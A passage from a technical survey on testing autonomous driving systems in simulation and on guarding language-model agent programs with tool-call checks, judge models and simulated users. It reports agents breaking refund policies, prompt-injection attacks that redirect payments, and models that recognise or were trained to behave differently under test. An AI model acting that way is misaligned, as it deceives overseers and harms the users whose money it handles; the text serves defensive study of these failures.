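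The simple simulator was a poor substitute for the detailed one. In a scenario where another car cuts in, a search using the simple simulator ran an average of 612 tests and found no failures that could be confirmed in the detailed one. A search using the detailed simulator ran 320 tests in the same time and found 129 failures. SimFusion uses the simple simulator only where a classifier predicts that the two will agree, and it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. However, when the researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 16% to 20% failed in the detailed one.

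Detailed simulators disagree with each other too. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested the same lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. When they searched for failures with one simulator at a time, 47% of the failures also occurred in the others. When each test had to score badly in two simulators at once, the share rose to 70%.

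### Runs that change when repeated

Even one simulator can give different verdicts on the same test. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA without changing anything. In 31.3% of them, the number of violations differed between repeats. One scenario, a meeting with another car at a four-way stop, had four different endings:

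- the car passed safely;
- the two cars blocked each other;
- they collided;
- they blocked each other, and the car then drove on and hit both the other car and a motorcyclist.

The driving network was fixed, so the researchers attribute the variation to the simulator. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, showed none in a separate test.

Such tests are called flaky, and how common they are depends on the set-up. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) examined two simulators. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) reports that the share of flaky tests in that study reached 68% or 74% in some configurations, depending on the kind of flakiness. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only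 1% to 5%. The causes include floating-point rounding, the order in which parallel processes run, and variation in the network's response time.

Flakiness makes search results look worse than they are, because a search keeps the lowest robustness value it finds, which favours runs that went badly by chance. It also makes a single pass weak evidence. Even ten passes in a row on the same test show only, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than about 26% of the time.

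### Rendered images and learned simulators

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the images. To isolate it, an engineer can record a real drive, recreate the same positions in the simulator, and run the network on both sets of pictures. The engineer can then compare an error table for each set, of the kind Păsăreanu and colleagues built for TaxiNet. If the network mistook a left heading for a straight one in 4% of the photographs and 15% of the rendered pictures, simulated tests would overstate how often that error occurs. The engineer should also compare how long errors last, since a tracker may work despite one missed image but fail after ten in a row.

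Learned simulators replace hand-built graphics, and sometimes the behaviour of other road users, with networks trained on recorded driving. The generator that Katz and colleagues trained for the taxiing aircraft is a small example. These networks can produce images that look more like real camera images, but they add a new source of error. If a generator leaves a pedestrian out of a few frames, the monitor still uses her true position and records a failure by the driving program to detect her. A generator is also likely to be least accurate in rare, dangerous situations, because its training data contains few of them.

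The gap between simulation and reality is easier to close for systems without a camera. Curcio and colleagues checked their neural controllers statistically in simulation, then ran them on a physical cart-pole and quadrotor. They report that the controllers worked on the hardware, even under strong disturbances, and that controllers verified over a larger region of starting states transferred better.

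### Triaging a simulated failure

A search may return hundreds of failures, and a track can test only a few. The following order puts the cheap checks first.

1. **Repeat the run.** Ten repeats are a reasonable start, since a test that fails 30% of the time has only a 3% chance of passing all ten. Record the share that fail, not just whether any did.
2. **Shorten it.** Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test and keeps each shorter version that still fails. Valle and colleagues adapted it to flaky systems by repeating runs and comparing the results statistically. In their tests on a lift-dispatching system and a small robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals.
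3. **Check that it was physically possible.** In one of Osikowicz and colleagues' CARLA runs, a software bug let the car drive through a street barrier. Overlapping objects and impossible accelerations are other warning signs.
4. **Check that it was avoidable.** Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of the braking car from the first section, which needs 25 metres to stop. Even with instant full braking, it hits her at about 9 metres per second. No better network would prevent this, though a program that drove more slowly past parked cars might.
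5. **Find the responsible part.** Rerun the test with the true positions in place of the network's answers, as in the TaxiNet study. Engineers can also replay one module alone. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, reproduced 658 collision failures by running only the planning module on recorded messages. The replays always gave the same result and took 44% to 78% less time.
6. **Try another simulator.** A failure in both is a stronger candidate for the track. If only one reports it, find out why before discarding it, because a simulator that supplies true positions cannot reproduce a perception failure.
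7. **Test it on the track.** Run each case several times, include some passes that lie near failures, and measure the timings that actually occurred.

Developers can run intermediate tests before a full track test. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation and real driving with two mixtures of them, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality testing, on a small physical vehicle. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle moves while a simulator supplies its surroundings, so testers don't need to put a physical dummy in front of it.

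A confirmed failure can have more than one remedy. *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) describes a VerifAI study in which a network estimated that traffic cones were 14.5 metres away when they were 30 metres away. The resulting manoeuvre broke an assumption of the controller. Seshia lists two repairs, redesigning the controller with updated assumptions or retraining the network on the images that led to the wrong estimates.

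### Monitors and fallback controllers

Some assumptions will fail in service however thorough the tests were. A run-time monitor checks them while the system operates and triggers a safer response when one no longer holds. For example:

| Assumption made in testing | What a monitor can check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The network overestimates distance by less than 3 metres | The difference from a radar reading | Use the shorter distance |
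| The road allows braking at 8 metres per second squared | Wheel slip and rain | Drive more slowly |
| The images resemble the tested ones | The network's internal values | Reject the image, and stop if this keeps happening |
| No driver cuts in at less than 15 metres | The tracked positions of other cars | Brake and save the recording |

The Simplex architecture applies this idea to the whole controller. It has a capable controller that may contain a network, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. SOTER, a framework from Seshia's group, is based on Simplex.

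The difficult part is switching early enough. Suppose the braking car's radar is never off by more than 1 metre, and a monitor reads it every tenth of a second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop and travels 2 metres between readings. The monitor should therefore take over and brake once the radar shows 28 metres or less. At the previous reading, the radar showed more than 28 metres, so the true distance was more than 27. The car has travelled 2 metres since then, so it still has more than the 25 metres it needs to stop.

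This argument holds whatever the network returns, so it needs no contract for the network, but it does depend on the radar, the brakes and the speed. The monitor also doesn't interfere with a network that works perfectly, because a reading of 28 metres means a true distance of at most 29, and the program already brakes below 30. If the radar could be off by 3 metres, the threshold would rise to 30 and the monitor would sometimes brake before the program did.

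Monitors for image networks give less certain results, because they must estimate whether the network is likely to misread an image. The TaxiNet safeguard described earlier, one such monitor, lowered both modelled failure probabilities but left the aircraft without about 18% of its images.

### A fallback that caused harm

A fallback response needs testing too, as an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

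The following month, Cruise filed a recall report with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and traced the defect to its collision-detection software. The software could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a person who was low on the ground in front of it. Pulling over is sensible after many minor crashes, but Cruise's tests had evidently not exposed the case in which it was dangerous.

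Most of the requirements in earlier sections would not have detected this failure either. If the robustness value is the smallest distance to a pedestrian, it reaches its minimum when the car hits her, and dragging her afterwards does not lower it. Many simulations also end at the first collision. To find the failure, an engineer would need scenarios that continue after a crash and a separate requirement that the car not move while somebody may be underneath it.

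### What to test again after retraining

Retraining changes the weights, so any result that depends on them no longer applies. The network verifier has to run again, and the count of failure-free runs restarts from zero. Engineers should rerun the old counterexamples, but they also need a fresh search, since squeezeDet showed new failures after each round of retraining. They should also repeat the tests that the old network passed, because extra training can make a network worse overall, as happened when TaxiNet was retrained with images of the runway intersection.

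When the network is replaced, a proof that the code is safe with any network that meets the contract remains valid, as does the argument for the radar monitor. The scenario programs and requirements can be reused. But a monitor that reads the network's internal values has to be rebuilt, because those values will have changed. Engineers should also repeat the comparison between rendered and real images, since the new network may rely on details that the old one didn't use and that the simulator renders badly.

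### What regulators accept

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. WP.29 adopted a global technical regulation alongside it for countries, such as the United States, that do not use the UN approval system.

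Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. They also need a safety management system that covers the vehicle from development to service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft technical regulation, explains that the draft relies on this approach instead of explicit performance figures and includes periodic internal and external audits.

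These rules accept simulation as evidence, together with track tests and real-world driving. The draft emphasised the credibility of the tests, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes frameworks for judging a simulation's credibility. A manufacturer would therefore have reason to include comparisons like the one at GoMentum for the kinds of scenario it relies on, and to report how often repeating a simulation changed the verdict.

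Regulatory approval doesn't settle whether a particular system is safe. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in the United States in 2020, is also built around a safety case and sets no pass mark for simulation or road tests. The developer has to justify why its mix of evidence is enough. The standard calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is false. For example, if the case assumes that drivers cut in sharply once in 1,000 trips and the fleet records it once in 500, the developer has to revise the failure estimate that used the assumed rate.

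## Programs that call language models

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In an agent program, ordinary code sends the model a conversation and a list of tools, such as "send an email", "edit a file" or "issue a refund". The model returns either a reply or a tool call, a request to run one tool with particular arguments. The code runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt, so the program, the model and the records the program changes form a closed loop. A typical system-level property is that the program never pays out more than $100.

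### How far network verifiers are from language models

Language models are transformers, and the transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP, the verifiers' competition, uses networks with at most 76,000 parameters. Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model by current standards, has about 9 billion, or roughly 120,000 times as many. It is about 65 times the size of VGG16, the largest network in the 2025 competition. The only language task that Kaulen and colleagues list uses a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts the practical limit for formal verifiers at about 10 million parameters and calls all current language models "effectively unverifiable".

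Memory is one obstacle to verifying language models, because the leading verifiers normally have to fit the network and their own calculations on a single graphics card. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split the work between two cards. One method halved peak memory but loosened the bounds on a small six-layer network by more than 700. The other left the bounds unchanged and cut memory by 34% to 39%, but neither saving is nearly enough for these verifiers to handle a language model.

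The number of possible inputs is also a problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try every one. A verifier that reads the weights could work on sets of texts instead, but nobody has a formula that defines a set such as all the emails a supplier might send.

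### A spending limit that holds for any model output

An analyst can instead let the model return anything. That approach proved nothing about Racetrack, whose program carried out whatever acceleration the network chose, but it can succeed if the code checks each action first. This program pays bills up to a total of $100, counted in cents:

```
1  spent := 0
2  repeat any number of times:
3      payee, amount := model(conversation)
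4      if amount is a whole number and amount > 0:
5          total := spent + amount
6          if total <= 10000:
7              spent := total
8              pay(payee, amount)
```

The proof is by induction. Before the first pass, `spent` is 0 and the program has paid nothing. Suppose that at the start of some pass, `spent` is at most 10,000 and the payments so far total at most `spent`. If either test fails, nothing changes. If both succeed, line 7 raises `spent` by `amount`, to at most 10,000, and line 8 pays no more than `amount`. Both bounds therefore hold at the start of the next pass, and the program never pays more than $100.

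The interval domain is precise enough to bound `spent` automatically. The model's output starts as ⊤, line 4 restricts the amount to at least 1, and line 6 restricts the total to [1, 10000]. The join with the starting value is [0, 10000], which is a fixpoint. The analyser does not use the model's weights, so the model's size does not affect the analysis.

Small mistakes in the code would break the argument. Without the test for a positive amount, the program would accept −1,000,000 cents from the model. The payment service might refuse this, but `spent` would fall by $10,000 and the program would then allow $10,100 in real payments. The proof also assumes whole numbers of unlimited size. If the program stored them in 32 bits and had already spent a dollar, an amount of 2,147,483,647 cents would typically make the sum on line 5 overflow to a negative number. The negative sum would pass the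 test on line 6, and the program would try to pay $21 million.

The proof holds even if the model is changed or an attacker has written part of the conversation. But it assumes that `pay` transfers the stated amount at most once, that all running copies of the program share one `spent`, and that the model has no other way to spend money, such as a tool that runs arbitrary commands. The proven property also doesn't restrict who gets paid, so an attacker could still receive the whole $100.

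### Rules in published agent programs

Several published systems run this kind of check before every tool call. Their rules can refer to earlier calls and company records as well as amounts.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Agent-C, which uses a solver to check each tool call a model proposes against the rules and the calls already made. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C blocks it and makes the model generate another. The researchers tested it on τ-bench, which simulates customer service under a written policy. In one task, a customer who paid by card asks for a refund to a PayPal account, but the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions and attempted the PayPal refund anyway. Agent-C looks up how the customer paid and blocks the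 call.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (*LEANGUARD*, 2026) wrote LeanGuard's checker in the proof assistant Lean and proved that it allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. LeanGuard records each call before the tool runs, as line 7 above does, so a payment whose outcome is unknown still counts against the budget.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also makes the model write a plan before it acts. The verifier Dafny checks every branch of the plan. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown. A monitor then checks the calls the model actually makes, because the model can depart from its plan. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, runs with plan verification but no monitor still contained 12 violations.

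A fourth system, NOMOS, uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, then applies them with ordinary code. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that many of the extracted rules could not work. For example, "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could start. Simple automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer.

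The table compares each system with the same model running without it.

| System and test | Model | Safety | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, customer service | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Conformance 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| Agent-C, customer service | GPT-5 | Conformance 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
| LeanGuard, customer service | Five Qwen models | Forbidden calls: at least 33 → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
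| LeanGuard, direct attacks | Five Qwen models | Successful attacks 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| NOMOS, attacks on banking tasks | gemma-4-26B | Successful attacks 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| SOTERIA, airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | Violations 11 → 0 | 64.0% → 88.0% |
| SOTERIA, files and documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Violations 34 → 0 | 30.2% → 18.6% |

The Agent-C figures count only tasks completed without a violation. In the attack rows, the last column gives success on tasks with no attack.

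The perfect safety scores are less impressive because the rules that block calls usually also define what counts as a violation. Yu and colleagues instead scored NOMOS against a separate reference version of the airline policy. The agent made 116 record-changing calls instead of 353, and the share that violated the reference policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. A more lenient reading of the policy's clause on customer confirmation lowers the starting figure to 36.8%.

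How a guard affects task completion depends heavily on what its rules permit. In LeanGuard's attack tests, the agent had permission to read records but not to change them, so most tasks that required a change failed. On telecom tasks, which rarely required a change, success stayed at about 75% while the share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. SOTERIA completed more airline tasks than the unguarded model but fewer file and document tasks. He and colleagues attribute the airline improvement to the guidance that the plan gives the model. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80.

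LeanGuard's repair tool can sometimes turn a blocked call into a permitted one. If a program has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the model proposes to spend 70, the tool can suggest 40 and prove that the rules allow it. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of their arguments, and the tool found a permitted version of 88. The researchers have not yet connected the tool to a running agent.

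### Harm that rules on tool calls miss

These rules govern actions, so they cannot stop harmful text in a reply. Some attacks on customer-service and travel agents needed only a harmful reply, and these succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. Under direct attack, guarded medical agents still gave manipulated diagnoses or ignored allergies in a substantial share of runs. A check on tool calls could catch these failures only if the reply itself counted as an action, and someone would then have to write a formula that defines bad medical advice.

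A permitted action can also be the wrong one. NOMOS's banking rules allow payments only to people whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. These rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent sent the attacker's payment to a known payee instead. They also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. To enforce such rules, the program must record where each piece of data came from, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) stresses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) builds this tracking into a programming language for agents, with a Lean-checked guarantee that covers every program written in it.

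Liveness properties are also difficult because a monitor can't make the model take a required action, although it can block a bad call. SOTERIA checks that every successful path through a plan includes the required follow-up, such as reading a file back after writing it, and checks again when the task ends. If the model stops early, the monitor can report the omission but can't complete the work. Consent is another gap. LeanGuard can require a confirmation from the customer, but its proof doesn't cover the step that decides whether a reply such as "fine, whatever" counts as confirmation.

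### Testing in a simulated workplace

When nobody can write a rule, engineers have to test. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, code simulates a company's records and tools, and a second language model plays the customer from written instructions. A third model can propose scenarios by taking a property such as "never refund a different account" and the transcripts of earlier attempts, and writing another customer's story or another document for the agent to read. LLM-Falsifier used a language model in much the same way to choose throttle settings. After each test, a judge model can read the transcript and decide whether the agent behaved acceptably.

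| Part | Falsifying a driving program | Testing an agent program |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Chooses numbers such as speeds and positions | A person or a model writes a scenario in words |
| Simulator | Computes motion and images | Code keeps the records; a model plays the user |
| Monitor | Computes a robustness value from exact positions | Code checks the records; a model judges the rest |

A simulated user can invalidate a test by departing from its instructions. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the user volunteers a phone number before the agent asks, which removes the step the task was meant to test. The agent's score may not reveal the user's error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing users on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start than the people did, and objected less when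 something went wrong.

An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points across user models. Agent-C's gains in completed tasks were smaller, at 3.4 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.5 points with GPT-5. Agents looked worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones when tested with simulated users rather than real people.

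### Errors by the judge

A judge model has to interpret a transcript, whereas a driving simulator's monitor works from exact positions. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same safety verdict as a manual check in 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%). Such agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail, a judge that passes every run agrees with people 95% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) criticises earlier work for measuring whether judges rank answers as people do rather than which failures they miss.

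*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) counts both kinds of error for an older judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which compared answers that agents gave with and without a memory of earlier work.

| 855 answers of each kind | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to people | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) |
| Safe answers that the judge called unsafe | 35 | 112 |
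| Unsafe answers that the judge missed | 4 | 2 |

Memory raised the unsafe share by 11 percentage points according to people and by 20 according to the judge. A standard correction subtracts the judge's false-alarm rate *f* from the share it flagged and divides the result by 1 − *f* − *m*, where *m* is its miss rate. With error rates measured on the answers without memory, this lowers the judge's figure for answers with memory only from 33.6% to 32%, still far above the people's 20.7%, because the judge raised false alarms much more often on those answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a judge's error rates on one agent cannot in general be applied to another, and recommends that people audit a random sample each time.

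Missed failures also weaken the zero-failure bound. If a judge misses half of all failures, *n* random runs without a warning show only that the failure rate is below about 6/*n*, rather than 3/*n*. Engineers should therefore use the judge only for what code can't check. Code can compare the final records with the correct ones, or count forbidden calls, without such errors.

### Searching without numbers

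Falsification tools rely on a search space in which a small step usually changes the situation only slightly. Customer stories have no obvious measure of distance, and changing one word can reverse an instruction. An engineer therefore has to reduce each story to features, such as the order's status or the payment method, before using Halton sampling or Gaussian processes. The sampler can then cover those features, but it does not search over the wording. Estimating a failure rate also requires the probability of each story in real use, which is harder to measure than how often drivers cut in.

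The score also gives a search less guidance. "Refunded the wrong account" is either true or false, so a conversation that nearly ended in a wrong refund scores the same as one that never came close. Some properties have a margin, such as the money left in a budget. A judge can rate the others out of ten, but its ratings have no fixed unit and may vary from run to run.

Repeating a test often changes the outcome, because programs usually sample the model's words at random and the simulated user varies as well. On the airline tasks, the unguarded agent that Yu and colleagues tested succeeded in all five attempts only about half as often as in a single attempt. This variation can be mistaken for an effect of the system under test. When LeanGuard explained its refusals to Qwen3.8-27B, the model failed 43 tasks that it had solved when LeanGuard refused without explanation. But it had received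 no refusal in 35 of the 43, so the explanations could not have caused those 35 failures. Engineers need to run each scenario several times, as they do with a flaky driving simulator.

### Models that recognise a test

Anyone relying on a simulated result also assumes that the model would behave the same way in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. A model that scores 0.89 rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 89% of the time. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal values of six models also distinguish test prompts from real ones.

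A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which researchers deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests, and another in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Running more simulations does not reduce this uncertainty, since every run may contain the same clues that it is a test. Engineers can remove obvious clues and compare test results with records from actual use.

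Tests of agent programs can also do real damage. In 2026, several test environments turned out to be connected to real systems, although their operators thought they were closed. Engineers therefore need to check tool calls during testing as well as in service. A check can block a forbidden call and record it, so the run still counts as a failure.
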